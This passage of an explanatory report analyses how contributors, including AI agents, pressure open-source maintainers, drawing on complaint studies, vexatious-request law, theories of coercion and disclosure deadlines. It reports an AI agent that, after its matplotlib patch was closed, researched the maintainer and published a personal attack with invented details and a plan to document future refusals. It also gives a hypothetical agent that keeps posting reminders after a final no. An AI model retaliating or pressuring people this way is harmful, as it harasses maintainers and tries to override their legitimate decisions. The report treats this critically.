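|---|---|---|
| Average length of involvement | 35 months | 8.3 months |
| Sent more than ten letters | 60% | 9% |
| Sought compensation | 61% | 58% |
| Sought retribution, such as a dismissal or prosecution | 43% | 11% |
| Changed the nature or grounds of the complaint | 31% | 0% |
| Behaved in an overly ingratiating way | 42% | 0% |
| Made threats by telephone or in person | 52% | 0% |
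| Complaint resolved at closure | 23% | 87% |

Staff had chosen the first group for its persistence, so the first two differences were almost guaranteed. The others are more informative. Both groups wanted money about equally often, but the persistent complainants were much more likely to want someone punished, and only they changed the grounds of their complaints, as Willoughby had done. Excessive friendliness also appeared only in the persistent group, so courtesy doesn't prove that a sender is harmless.

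The last row shows that most of the controls had their complaints resolved and most of the persistent complainants did not, so the study partly compares people who got an answer they could accept with people who didn't. The researchers had hoped to find out whether poor treatment early on created persistent complainants. Ombudsman staff judged that the first agency had handled the complaint properly in only about half of the cases in each group, with no significant difference between the groups. But this finding reflects only the staff's impressions, because nobody asked the complainants.

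A high message count is also weaker evidence that someone is troublesome than the table might suggest. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 complainants are unusually persistent and the study's percentages hold for everyone. About 6 of those 10 would send more than ten letters, and so would about 89 of the other 990. An office that treated the eleventh letter as a warning sign would mostly flag ordinary people with long-running complaints.

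### Thirty courteous messages about a correct patch

Regulators have begun to apply the older tests to machine-written messages. After public authorities reported a rise in AI-generated freedom of information requests, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) issued advice in May 2026, announced in *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026). Under the ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, using AI does not in itself make a request invalid, but an authority may consider refusing if someone uses AI to keep asking for much the same information or to pursue a matter the authority has already told them is closed.

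In the earlier example of the agent and the date library, suppose the maintainer doesn't respond until the tenth day, after the agent's tenth follow-up. They reply that another package will soon handle all non-English dates, that the decision is final, and that they would like the reminders to stop. The agent thanks them, then posts twenty more reminders, one a day.

If each message takes three minutes to open, read and dismiss, thirty take an hour and a half, enough time for the maintainer to do three reviews. At seven messages a week, that is 21 minutes out of five free hours, which is irritating but bearable. If twenty agents with twenty operators did the same, the messages would take seven hours a week and the maintainer would have no time left for reviews. Each operator could truthfully say that their own agent had taken very little of the maintainer's time. The ICO lets authorities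 take account of a group that uses AI in a campaign, but unrelated operators aren't running a campaign, and it would be unfair to condemn one agent for what the other nineteen did. A limit on follow-ups that applies to everyone would work better.

The thread also shows whether a message has a foundation, because it records what the maintainer has said and what the agent has added. The first ten messages had some foundation because the maintainer might have missed the patch, but this became less likely with each message, and one a day was far too many. After the reply, news that the other package also misreads Portuguese dates would still have a foundation, but news that the tests still pass has none, since nobody had questioned the code.

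A contributor has no right to a merge, even when the patch is correct, so correctness doesn't earn an agent more patience. The maintainer can accept that a patch works and still not want it. A person who requests information, by contrast, has a legal right to it unless an exception applies. The high hurdle in Arden's judgment therefore doesn't apply to a volunteer who owes nobody an answer. Having a thread muted is also a milder consequence than a criminal conviction. A maintainer can reasonably stop the messages much sooner than a public authority could.

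Motive is much harder to establish. If the messages come from a scheduled job that the operator never checks, nobody may want to wear the maintainer down. The harassment Act's phrase "ought to know" offers a way round this, because an operator who can read the thread ought to know what it contains, at least once the maintainer has clearly said no. Lord Sumption's rationality test can also be applied to behaviour, since a maintainer can't inspect an agent's reasoning but can see whether its messages change in response to an answer. If the agent is set to post every day until the patch is merged, no reply except acceptance will stop it. A maintainer who refuses then loses three minutes a day, and because the messages give no reason to accept except to stop losing that time, they work as pressure whether or not anyone meant them to.

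Distress is an uncertain guide because one maintainer would filter the messages and forget them, while another would come to dread opening the project's page. That dread is real even if the sender is a program, but we can only guess whether the agent was trying to cause it. The tribunal in Sanders's case avoided this difficulty by finding that his emails had a harassing effect on staff, while accepting that he had never intended one.

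Suppose instead that the maintainer had never replied. Under Dransfield, an authority's failure to deal with earlier requests counts in the requester's favour, and an unanswered contributor deserves similar allowance. The First-tier Tribunal rejected the idea that delay justifies unlimited chasing, but Sanders could complain to a regulator, which most contributors cannot do. Pace then matters a great deal. Thirty weekly messages would span about seven months and take up three minutes of the maintainer's time each week, and LLVM's developers have advised an ignored contributor to keep pinging in much this way. Thirty messages in a month would be hard to justify even without a refusal. The maintainer could write a one-sentence refusal in a minute, and it would set a clear date, like June 2007 in Willoughby's case, after which the same message would have no foundation.

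### Calling a critic vexatious to avoid an answer

*In defence of complainants* (Pal, 2004) argues, against the Lester study, that an institution that may stop listening to persistent people can use that power on anyone who is right and inconvenient. No independent lawyer had examined the complaints, so readers could not know how many were justified. Many letters and phone calls may be a normal reaction to an office that loses correspondence and ignores questions, and labelling people who persist is a convenient way to silence critics.

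A test based on burden will sometimes stop a person who is right, and Sanders's case shows that this worry is serious. In March 2024 the Financial Ombudsman Service admitted that it had removed too much from a recording he had been trying to obtain of a call about his complaint. The tribunal treated this as background because it had to judge his requests as they stood when he made them. Such a test can be justified only if the person can still take the matter somewhere else, which is why the tribunal put so much weight on his right to complain to the Commissioner.

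Information law has safeguards against misuse of the label "vexatious". Authorities must judge the request and not the requester, so somebody with a long history can still make a new request that deserves an answer. The ICO's *What does vexatious mean?* recommends looking for workable alternatives before refusing. The ICO also expects authorities to keep a log of the evidence, and doesn't let them rely on anything that happened after the deadline for responding, normally 20 working days. Otherwise an authority could provoke an angry letter by delaying and then cite the letter as proof that the request was vexatious.

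Outside review is the most effective check on authorities. In the ICO's *Cabinet Office* (2018), a government department refused a request on grounds of cost, then called it vexatious once the Commissioner was investigating. The Commissioner found that the department had not shown the request was vexatious. In *Keith Kennaugh v The Information Commissioner* (2026), an authority had not replied at all, on the ground that the request was vexatious. The Upper Tribunal held that the Commissioner and the First-tier Tribunal had to decide whether the request was in fact vexatious.

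Maintainers can copy some of this with little effort by giving a reason once, linking to it when the question comes back, and reading a later message if it contains something new. A large project can ask a second maintainer to review the case before anyone blocks a contributor. The date library has no second maintainer, so the public thread is the only check. Outsiders can compare the patch, the reason for refusing it and the twenty messages that followed, provided the maintainer locks the thread instead of deleting it.

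## Reasons, pressure and threats: when a stated consequence is coercive

The agent that posted thirty polite reminders never said what would happen if the maintainer kept refusing. Other contributors say that users will suffer, that they will take their code or money elsewhere, or that they will put the refusal on record. Maintainers need to tell which of these statements are threats, because some contain useful information and others are politely worded threats that they might give in to without recognizing them. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about what separates a threat from a warning or an offer. Security researchers routinely announce that they will publish a flaw on a set date, and the software industry has largely come to accept this.

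### Persuasion, manipulation, pressure and coercion

Persuading someone means giving them reasons that bear on the decision and leaving them free to find those reasons weak. A contributor can persuade a maintainer by pointing to a failing test or by arguing that the reviewer has misread a function.

Manipulation is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) describes three families of accounts. In the first, manipulation bypasses the target's reason, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. But nagging and guilt trips also seem manipulative, even though their targets usually notice and think about them. The second treats manipulation as trickery that gets someone to adopt a false belief, an unsuitable emotion, or a bad reason that looks like a good one. The third treats it as pressure that falls short of coercion.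 In an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient, though not convinced, takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor.

So a contributor who nags is a manipulator on some accounts but not others. This report separates trickery from pressure because maintainers need different defences against them. From here on, manipulation means winning acceptance by giving the decision-maker a false picture of the reasons. Pressure still means making refusal burdensome without showing that the contribution deserves acceptance. Coercion is pressure through a threat to make someone worse off than they are entitled to be if they refuse.

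A contributor who wants a patch merged into the date library could persuade the maintainer with honest timings, or manipulate them by giving timings from a faster computer without saying so. Asking for a merge three times a day would be pressure, and threatening to post the maintainer's home address would be coercion.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values that the company wants its Claude models to have, including honesty and avoiding harm, and Anthropic uses the document in training them. A third-party summary, also called *Claude's Constitution*, lists "non-manipulative" among the honesty standards, next to "truthful" and "non-deceptive", which suggests that the word mainly refers to trickery. A model that met this standard wouldn't invent benchmark results or satisfied users. It might still keep sending reminders after the tenth, since truthful reminders don't deceive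 anyone, although the aim of avoiding harm might rule them out.

Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document. The operator's instruction file may also conflict with it. A maintainer who learns that an agent runs on Claude therefore knows something about what its developer intended, but still has to judge the message itself.

### A simple model of the decision

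The difference between reasons and pressure is easier to see with numbers. As an illustration only, suppose that a maintainer merges a change when

m + k > 0

where m is the merit of merging, as the maintainer judges it, and k is the personal cost to them of continuing to refuse. Only the effects of the contribution itself count towards m, which is negative if the maintainer thinks the project is better off without the change. Reasons change m, and pressure changes k. To make the two comparable, measure both in hours of the maintainer's time.

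A contributor submits a fix for Portuguese dates that slows down the whole library. The maintainer expects it to cause four hours more work than it is worth, so m = −4. Nobody is chasing the maintainer, so k = 0. The sum is −4, and the maintainer refuses the fix. If the contributor then rewrites it and shows that the slowdown has gone, m might rise to 1. The sum would then be 1, and the maintainer would merge the fix.

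Suppose instead that the contributor leaves the patch as it was and sets an agent to post about it every day. The maintainer expects another hundred messages at three minutes each, which is five hours. Now m = −4 and k = 5, so the sum is again 1 and the maintainer merges the slow patch. This spares the maintainer the messages, but some of the harm falls on the library's users. A contributor could get the same result by faking the timings, which would raise the maintainer's estimate of m to 1 while the true merit stayed at −4.

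In this model, k counts only burdens that merging would end. The maintainer can't get back the time they spent on old messages, so those messages matter only as a sign that more will come. k also can't be much larger than the burden of the easiest alternative to merging. If muting the thread takes a minute and has no other drawback, a hundred future messages should add only about a minute to k, even if dealing with them would take five hours. Pressure inside a thread is therefore weak against someone willing to mute it. Many maintainers aren't willing, because the next message might contain a real bug report. They also can't mute an article about them on someone else's site.

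If pressure meant anything that raises k, the ordinary reminder that LLVM's rules recommend would count as pressure, because every ping raises k a little. A contributor who pings once may ping again, and that expected message would take three minutes, or 0.05 hours, to handle. If the maintainer had put the patch at m = −0.03, the prospect of one more ping would change the decision. Setting a threshold doesn't help much, because any number of hours would be arbitrary and maintainers differ in how many they can spare.

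A better test is to imagine that an assistant reads all the maintainer's messages and passes on only what could help with the decision. The assistant would pass on a ping after three weeks of silence, since the maintainer may have missed the patch, but not the twentieth reminder after a final answer. If that reminder affects the decision, it does so through the burden of dealing with it. When a message contains a useful software test and an insult, the assistant can pass on just the software test. This method sorts messages by what they can add to the decision and doesn't reveal the sender's intent, so a nervous newcomer's message may be filtered out even if they didn't mean to apply pressure.

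The model also wrongly treats m and k as independent. An insult might raise k by two hours but lower m by three, because the maintainer now thinks less of the contributor's judgement. The insult then backfires, but it is still pressure. A maintainer may also expect that giving in once will encourage the next person to try the same thing, and count that against merging.

A more serious limitation is that the sum doesn't distinguish a threat from a reward. If a company offers money for a merge, or already pays and says it will stop without one, refusing means going without the money. The amounts could be identical, yet most people would see a difference between the two cases.

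### The baseline account of threats

The usual way to draw this distinction goes back to a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick. A post on the philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians quotes a definition of coercion that most theorists could accept: "threatening to do something bad to someone unless they do what you want". But a consequence is bad only by comparison with something else. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* explains that accounts in Nozick's tradition typically compare the proposal with a baseline, meaning the person's situation without the threat.

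Applied to a contributor who writes "merge this or I will do X", the account has five premises:

- X depends on the decision. If the contributor will do X whatever the maintainer decides, they aren't threatening to do it.
- The contributor controls X, or wants the maintainer to think so. Otherwise "X will happen" is a warning.
- The contributor mentions X in order to get the merge.
- X would leave the maintainer worse off than the baseline. A proposal that only makes them better off for merging is an offer.
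- The maintainer gives in, at least partly because of X.

According to E-International Relations' *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?*, Nozick's account counts a threat as coercion only if the person complies. That makes sense for a court deciding whether to blame a bank clerk for handing over money. A maintainer has to decide how to treat a threat before giving in to it, so for their purposes an attempt to force compliance is enough to count as coercion.

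Philosophers disagree most about the baseline, which on one reading is the normal and expected course of events. *Coercion* (2026), a course handout, gives Harry Frankfurt's objection to this reading. A merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than they expected, but is only making them a poorer offer. Open source has many similar cases. A volunteer who has answered newcomers' questions for two years might say they will stop unless the maintainer merges their patch. The project would be worse off than it expected to be, but the volunteer never owed it those answers.

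The same baseline fails in the opposite direction when abuse is prolonged. Suppose an account has insulted the maintainer every week since spring and now promises to stop if the patch goes in. The insults have become the normal course of events, so a promise to end them looks like a generous offer. The longer the abuse had lasted, the more innocent the proposal would seem, which no sensible theory of escalating pressure can accept.

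The alternative is to ask what the person is owed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* lists Alan Wertheimer and Joseph Raz among the philosophers who set the baseline morally. The maintainer is entitled not to be insulted every week, so a proposal to continue the insults unless the patch is merged is a threat, however long the insults have gone on. The maintainer isn't entitled to the volunteer's free labour, so withdrawing it isn't coercive.

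If coercion depends on what people owe each other, nobody can say whether a proposal is coercive until they have settled those obligations, which the two sides often disagree about. This view also makes coercion less useful for explaining why an act is wrong. Zimmerman, in *Coercive Wage Offers*, traces the conviction that coercion is wrong to the idea that it undermines freedom. But a police officer who says "stop or I'll arrest you" restricts a burglar's freedom as surely as a robber restricts a victim's. If only the robber coerces, because only the victim had a right to be left alone, then the robber's threat is wrong mainly because it violates that right.

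Wertheimer thought that several baselines were useful and that the choice depended on what was at issue. For a maintainer deciding whether to treat a message as misconduct, the better baseline seems to be what the maintainer is owed. The law and the project's code of conduct define much of this. Maintainers are entitled not to suffer abuse, lies about them, exposure of their private details or interference with their accounts. They have no comparable claim to a contributor's work, money or good opinion. A contributor who withdraws these to force a merge is applying pressure, and a project may decide not to tolerate it, but calling it coercion would be an exaggeration.

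Some philosophers would also require a coercive threat to be strong. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reserve "coercion" for incentives that no rational person could reasonably be expected to resist. By that standard, almost nothing a stranger writes in a pull request is coercive, since the maintainer can close the page. It is more practical to recognize small threats as threats and respond in proportion.

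### Consequences that contributors mention

"Users will hit this bug" is normally a warning, because the contributor doesn't control the harm. If the prediction is right, it is a reason to fix the code, and the maintainer can check it by asking how many people have reported the problem and what happens to them. The statement becomes manipulation if the contributor inflates the numbers or invents the users, as probably happened in the xz campaign. It becomes a threat if the contributor controls the harm, for instance by planning to tell users to email the maintainer. Adding "and they will know whose fault it is" shifts attention from the bug to the maintainer and makes refusal more unpleasant without making the patch any better.

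Forking a project means copying its code and developing the copy separately. Open-source licences permit this, so a contributor who says "we will fork" is announcing something they may do without asking. Saying so can be considerate, because the maintainer learns that the contributor has another way to get what they need, and the argument can end there. A maintainer who fears losing users may feel pressured, but has no right to keep them. The maintainer's right to honest treatment does rule out threats to lie, such as a threat to tell everyone that the original library is dead. An announcement that comes from an agent is weaker evidence of demand, because an agent can make a fork in a minute and never look at it again.

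The two baselines differ most when a sponsor says, "We will stop funding this." If a company has paid for the date library's test servers for three years, that funding is part of the normal course of events, and losing it would hurt. But the company owes the maintainer nothing further unless it promised to keep paying. Some sponsors have a reason to stop that would hold even if the maintainer never heard it. A company that needs Portuguese dates may sensibly spend its budget on a library that handles them, and telling the maintainer early gives them time to find other funds. Another sponsor might have no use for Portuguese dates and mention the money only because one of its employees wrote the patch. That sponsor is using the money to pressure the maintainer, and neither the law nor most codes of conduct would stop it. The maintainer's best protection is to have more than one sponsor.

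"This refusal will be documented" is the most ambiguous of these statements, because whether it is a threat depends on what the record would contain and who would read it. The pull request page already records the refusal, and a note in the library's manual that Portuguese dates don't work would help users. The agent in the matplotlib incident, by contrast, planned to document future cases where maintainers turned it away.

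Whether a warning about publication is coercive also depends on whether a merge would prevent publication. A contributor may ask for a merge and may publish a truthful account of a refusal, so, as in an old puzzle about blackmail, it is hard to see what is wrong with saying "merge this or I'll publish". The maintainer has no right to escape truthful criticism, so the proposal hardly looks coercive on the moral baseline. But someone who thinks the public needs to know should not offer silence in exchange for a merge, and someone who does presumably cares more about the merge. The offer is strong evidence that the account's purpose is to make refusal harder. A maintainer can test this by asking, "Would you still publish if we merged it?"

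Contributors often leave the condition out of a threat. "I'd hate for this to end up on social media" contains no "unless", so the sender can deny that they meant one. Under Gregory Whitfield's definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a manipulator uses methods that "obscure and render deniable" their intentions. But a maintainer who searches for hidden threats will mistake clumsy sentences from people writing in their second language for threats. A maintainer can fairly infer a threat when the sender can bring about the consequence, has already done something that makes it believable, and adds nothing to the discussion of the code by mentioning it. In the earlier example, the list of maintainers who ignore their users met all three conditions because it was already online with the maintainer's name at the top.

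If any of this is missing, the maintainer can ask the contributor to say plainly what they intend. An honest contributor will usually be embarrassed and explain. An agent may apologize fluently and then carry out the plan anyway, so its next action is better evidence than its reply. If the agent has an account on a publishing platform and a record of using it, the maintainer faces the same risk of publication regardless of what anyone meant, and the operator is the person who can remove that risk.

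### Vulnerability disclosure deadlines

Security researchers routinely tell some of the world's largest companies "We will publish in 90 days," which sounds like a threat. They mean that they will publish details of a vulnerability, a flaw that attackers can use to break into or damage a system. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws in Google's and other companies' software, sends the maker a private technical report and states when it will make the details public.

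Google Project Zero (2019) says that for more than a decade its researchers had let vendors choose when to publish vulnerabilities. Many fixes took over six months and some never came. Under the deadlines, vendors fixed 95.5% of 2,131 vulnerabilities before the details came out, by the team's count in July 2025. One company responded 40% faster than before and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. The team chose these two examples, and companies may have been getting faster anyway, but general improvement is unlikely to explain the change from many fixes taking over six months, and some never coming, to 95.5% arriving before publication.

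Project Zero recently made its rules stricter. It used to wait another 30 days after a timely fix so that users could install the fix. The team dropped that extra month in a post that Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* dates to 13 November 2026. It now publishes on the deadline whether or not a fix exists. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that the team made the change because language models help attackers find the same flaws sooner and work backwards from a patch to an attack almost at once. Another reason is that the team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year, which leaves no time to negotiate over each one.

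Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened the deadlines for flaws that the company finds with Claude. The table compares Project Zero's rules with Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline in late 2026 | 90 days | 90 days |
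| Later deadlines | 60 days from 2 February 2027, 30 days from 3 January 2028 | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others |
| If the maker fixes the flaw early | The date stays the same | Anthropic generally waits 30 days after the patch before publishing full details (45 days under the old policy) |
| Extra time | Rare exceptions, mainly for hardware | 14 days on request if the maker is making progress, and more for unusually difficult fixes |
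| If attackers are already using the flaw | A separate Google policy applies | 7 days, with a possible 7 more |

These deadlines are a form of pressure, and Project Zero calls them an incentive. The technical report raises m, the merit of making a fix, and the date raises k. If the baseline is what companies expect to happen, the first deadlines were threats because companies expected silence, but later ones weren't because companies had come to expect deadlines. It would be odd if habit alone had made the practice legitimate. A baseline of what the company is owed gives a more consistent answer. A company has no right to have a stranger keep a danger secret from the people exposed to it, so announcing publication has never been coercive.

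This pressure is acceptable mainly because the finder fixes the rule in advance. Project Zero chose its 90-day deadline before it found the flaw or knew how the maker would respond, so the date can't be a punishment for a rude reply. Blackmail also depends on offering silence in exchange for something, whereas under the new policy the details come out whatever the maker does. The maker can influence only whether users are protected by then.

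A deadline that the finder can move as a favour is easier to misuse. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its constitution for holding its models to firm rules in some cases, because a lack of firm commitments can create incentives for manipulation. The company's own deadlines have been less firm. Earlier in 2026, the security firm VulnCheck pointed out that ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit without publication. In November, Anthropic gave maintainers with overdue high- and critical-severity flaws another 30 days. Many of them were probably grateful for the leniency, but it makes the next deadline harder to believe.

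It also matters that the rule applies to everyone, including the finder. Project Zero handles reports on Google's products the same way as reports to other companies. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, as updated on 3 November 2026, listed six flaws past their deadline, one in a Samsung product and five in Google's own Android and Pixel products. Two of the Pixel flaws dated from 17 March. Across 2,103 reports, the team had granted only ten extensions outside its normal rules.

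A disclosure policy can treat every company the same once a flaw is reported and still affect one competitor much more often than the rest, because researchers may not examine every company's products equally. Willis (2025) announced that Google's Project Zero would begin publicly naming the maker and product about a week after each report, without technical details. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) objected that Google isn't neutral, because it benefits when its researchers reduce confidence in competitors' products. Of the 44 reports still within their deadline on the November list, 33 concerned Apple. There may be a good technical reason, since most of those flaws were in image-handling code that the team was evidently searching at the time.

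Finally, the deadline protects third parties. If attackers may find the same flaw, keeping it secret leaves users exposed without their knowing it. Such rediscovery has become more likely. According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, the company's programme for paying outsiders who report flaws in its products now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. Some of that increase must come from people running the same tools on the same code, but attackers can run those tools too.

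Publication also puts users at risk. Google Project Zero used to argue that turning one of its reports into a working attack took so much skill that anyone who could do it hardly needed the report. That argument is now much weaker. If language models can turn a patch into an attack almost immediately, they can presumably do the same with a detailed report. The case for deadlines now depends more on the claim that attackers would have found the flaw anyway. Companies that Project Zero consulted worried mainly that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers, and the team phased in the shorter deadlines over more than a year.

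Unpaid maintainers have a stronger complaint because, unlike companies, they can't hire people to meet a deadline. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, predicted that maintainers would "burn out and give up". By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, although many of the reports were probably recent. Some of the reports were also wrong. By early November, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, had checked 34 of the 45 reports he received from Anthropic. Nineteen of those 34 weren't vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

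The date library's maintainer has five free hours a week, or about 21 hours in 30 days. If 45 reports arrived together and each took half an hour to check, checking alone would take 22.5 hours. The deadline would pass before the maintainer had fixed anything, even though no single report would be unfair. Anthropic tries to prevent this by having a person confirm most findings, including a candidate patch where it can, and agreeing on a pace with a project before sending it large numbers of reports. Without such limits, the practice would be much harder to justify when the maintainers are volunteers, who never promised anyone a fix.

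An agent could properly use a disclosure deadline if, for example, it discovered that a malformed date crashes any server running a particular date library. It reports the flaw privately, cites its operator's published policy and states the disclosure deadline. If the maintainer decides not to fix the flaw, the agent can publish that decision with a technical explanation. Project Zero does this when a software maker declines to act, and users can then protect themselves. But the deadline has to be for removing the danger, not for merging the agent's own patch. Makers sometimes respond to Project Zero by temporarily switching off the affected code, and the library's maintainer should be equally free to remove the vulnerable function or write a different fix. An agent that says "Merge my patch within 30 days or I publish" would be using a safety rule to get its code accepted.

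A contributor whose Portuguese fix was refused can't use the practice. The bug is already public, so users would learn nothing new on day 90. The contributor would also be choosing the date after the refusal, for this maintainer only, and would presumably drop the plan in return for a merge.

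## When attention moves from the code to the person

The agent in the matplotlib incident responded to a maintainer's refusal by publishing an attack on the maintainer. It set no deadline and offered no bargain. Before the attack, it had behaved much like a conscientious newcomer. It blogged about its work, so we can follow the change almost step by step.

### From failed checks to a public attack

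Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. One of its volunteer maintainers, Scott Shambaugh, noticed that a function for joining arrays of numbers was slower than the alternatives. He wrote an issue, labeled "Good first issue", that proposed a replacement. An agent using the name MJ Rathbun responded with a pull request.

*First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), a blog post dated 10 February, describes how the agent wrote a script that replaced all 52 uses of the function across 20 files. Matplotlib's automated checks failed almost at once. The old function can join a table to a single column, but the replacement needs arrays of compatible shapes, and the script had ignored this difference. The agent worked out which cases were safe and cut the change to 9 replacements in 4 files, which passed the checks. It then planned to wait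 for a review and perhaps add tests.

This is ordinary, useful persistence. The agent treated the failure as information about the patch and came back with a smaller, better one.

Shambaugh closed the pull request on 11 February. He explained that the agent's website identified it as an AI agent and that "this issue is intended for human contributors", as quoted in Mossdorf's *WTF*, a report for the German technology site heise. He didn't criticise the code. Matplotlib's policy already required all new code to have a human in the loop who could show that they understood the change.

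The agent then looked into Shambaugh. Under the heading "Research the target", *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026) lists the commands that fetched his GitHub profile and the issues and pull requests he had written for matplotlib. The agent found at least seven merged performance improvements by Shambaugh and noted that one had brought a 25% speed-up, while its own rejected patch brought 36%.

The agent used this in a post of about 1,100 words on its website, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It accused Shambaugh of prejudice and attributed the closure to "insecurity, plain and simple", the reaction of someone protecting a "little fiefdom". In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) adds that the agent searched the wider internet for personal information about him and presented invented details as fact.

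Finally, the agent returned to the closed pull request and left a comment, which Willison (2026) reproduces. The comment linked to the post and ended, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." The link in the first version was broken, so the agent deleted that comment and posted it again.

According to the agent, all this took two hours. Activity data that Shambaugh collected for *Forensics and More Fallout* shows that the agent's GitHub account was active day and night for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack was published eight hours into that period.

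In *Two Hours of War*, the agent called the post and comment a "Counterattack" and said it would watch whether Shambaugh responded or "doubles down", consider appealing to matplotlib's other maintainers "if the gatekeeping continues", keep contributing to open source, and document future incidents. A disappointed contributor should consider appealing to other maintainers after a refusal, but the agent considered this only as a possible step after the attack.

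Shambaugh replied in the thread courteously and at some length. He wrote that anyone who disputes a closure should first comment to ask for an explanation, and that personal attacks like these would normally bring an immediate ban, but that he would hold off to see how the unusual situation developed. The agent apologised about a day after its attack.

### The message where the subject changes

The comment with the link shifts the pull request thread from the patch to the person. Shambaugh could not have anticipated this, because people can look up his public contributions without his knowing. The comment contains no defence of the patch. It refers to "your gatekeeping behavior" and "your prejudice", and its only remark about code is a demand for a different policy.

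Together, the comment and the post name the decision-maker, accuse him of inconsistency and attribute motives to him. It helps to distinguish these three acts because honest contributors routinely name maintainers, sometimes have to allege inconsistency, and rarely need to guess at motives.

Naming someone is very weak evidence of pressure. GitHub shows who closed a pull request, and a contributor who writes "@maintainer, could you explain this?" is only addressing the person who knows the answer. Naming someone in a headline puts more pressure on that person, because people who search for the name may find the post long after the patch is forgotten. Shambaugh wondered how a future employer's chatbot would interpret the post about him.

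An accusation of inconsistency can be a good argument because both sides can check it. Shambaugh refused the agent's patch under a rule about who could take the issue, so the agent's comparison of a 25% speed-up with a 36% one was irrelevant. It would have been a strong argument if he had refused the patch for being too slow. The agent didn't cite a relevant precedent, such as another agent's pull request that Shambaugh had merged on an issue for beginners.

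The claim about motives is the most damaging of the three and the hardest to answer. Shambaugh couldn't prove that he felt secure. The agent was ready to read another explanation of the policy as doubling down, and the most convincing way to show that he didn't feel threatened would have been to merge the patch. A maintainer can run a test to answer a false claim about the code, but can only ignore a false claim about their character or argue about themselves.

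A maintainer can check whether a personal criticism bears on a decision by imagining that a colleague had handled the same pull request. Matplotlib's policy closed the patch to agents whichever maintainer handled it, so a colleague would presumably have closed the pull request too. Shambaugh's record and supposed insecurity therefore did not explain the outcome.

Some personal criticism passes this test easily. For example, the date library's maintainer might refuse the Portuguese fix because another package will take over non-English dates, without mentioning that they work for the company selling that package. The maintainer's job matters because someone without it might well have decided differently. A contributor who discovers it can link to the evidence, ask the maintainer to disclose the job, and propose that somebody independent look at the reasons. They don't have to call the maintainer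 greedy, because a conflict of interest comes from the maintainer's position, whatever their motives.

A complaint about unequal treatment is a harder case, because the contributor has to do the same kind of research as the agent. Say they go through the library's history and find that the maintainer merged 18 of 20 untested patches from friends but refused 9 of 10 from strangers because they lacked tests. Their complaint names the maintainer and alleges inconsistency. It is still fair, because the contributor compares patches with the same defect, includes the cases that don't fit the pattern, and asks for one rule for everybody, which the maintainer can grant. The maintainer may also have a good reply, such as that the friends always add tests within a week.

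A maintainer who treated every remark about themselves as pressure would misjudge both of these contributors and the anxious newcomer who writes, "Have I done something to annoy you?" They would also miss the agent that posts thirty polite reminders without mentioning a person. Personal focus is a useful marker mainly when the message makes claims about character or motive that the maintainer can't check or act on. Even then, one angry sentence from a tired human is weak evidence. The 1,100 words that an agent researched and wrote about Shambaugh, then linked where his colleagues would see them, are much stronger evidence.

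The attack was probably both retaliation for the first refusal and pressure against the next, though there is reasonable doubt about the pressure. The agent never offered to take the post down in return for a merge, so Shambaugh couldn't have escaped it by giving in, and the attack doesn't fit the definition of coercion very well. But the agent still demanded a different decision in its comment, and any maintainer who read its plan to document future incidents could see what another refusal might lead to.

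### The argument that only the code should count

The agent had a serious argument, which the personal attack made easy to overlook. A speed-up is the same whoever writes it. Reviewers who consider an author's identity can be swayed by prejudice, and judging the code alone protects newcomers without a reputation. The agent could also point out that it had fixed its mistakes, the checks passed, and nobody had found a fault in the patch. If a maintainer had closed a human's correct patch because of the person's nationality, most people would side with the contributor.

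Tim Hoffmann, another matplotlib maintainer, replied in the thread that review time was short. On this view, a rule about agents is partly about the volume of contributions, because maintainers have to decide what to read before they know whether the code is good.

This reply justifies limits on agents in general, but it doesn't quite justify closing this patch. A change of about nine lines takes little time to review, and Shambaugh had already opened the page. For an ordinary issue, the agent could fairly have said that reviewing the patch would be quicker.

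The maintainers' reason for keeping the issue for newcomers is more convincing here. In *More Things Have Happened*, Shambaugh explains that he had found and benchmarked the speed-up himself, and that writing up the issue took him longer than making the change would have. He wrote it up so that an inexperienced programmer could learn to contribute with maintainers' help, and might stay. The patch itself was a small part of what he wanted. Merging the agent's patch would have taken the exercise away from newcomers for a small gain in speed. The agent measured a drop from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds, so a program would have to run the operation about 134,000 times to save one second.

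So "judge the code, not the coder" misdescribes what the maintainers were judging. A teacher who sets a class an easy problem can turn down a correct answer from a passing expert without being prejudiced against experts. The comparison with nationality also fails, because excluding agents serves the purpose of welcoming newcomers, which excluding people by nationality would defeat.

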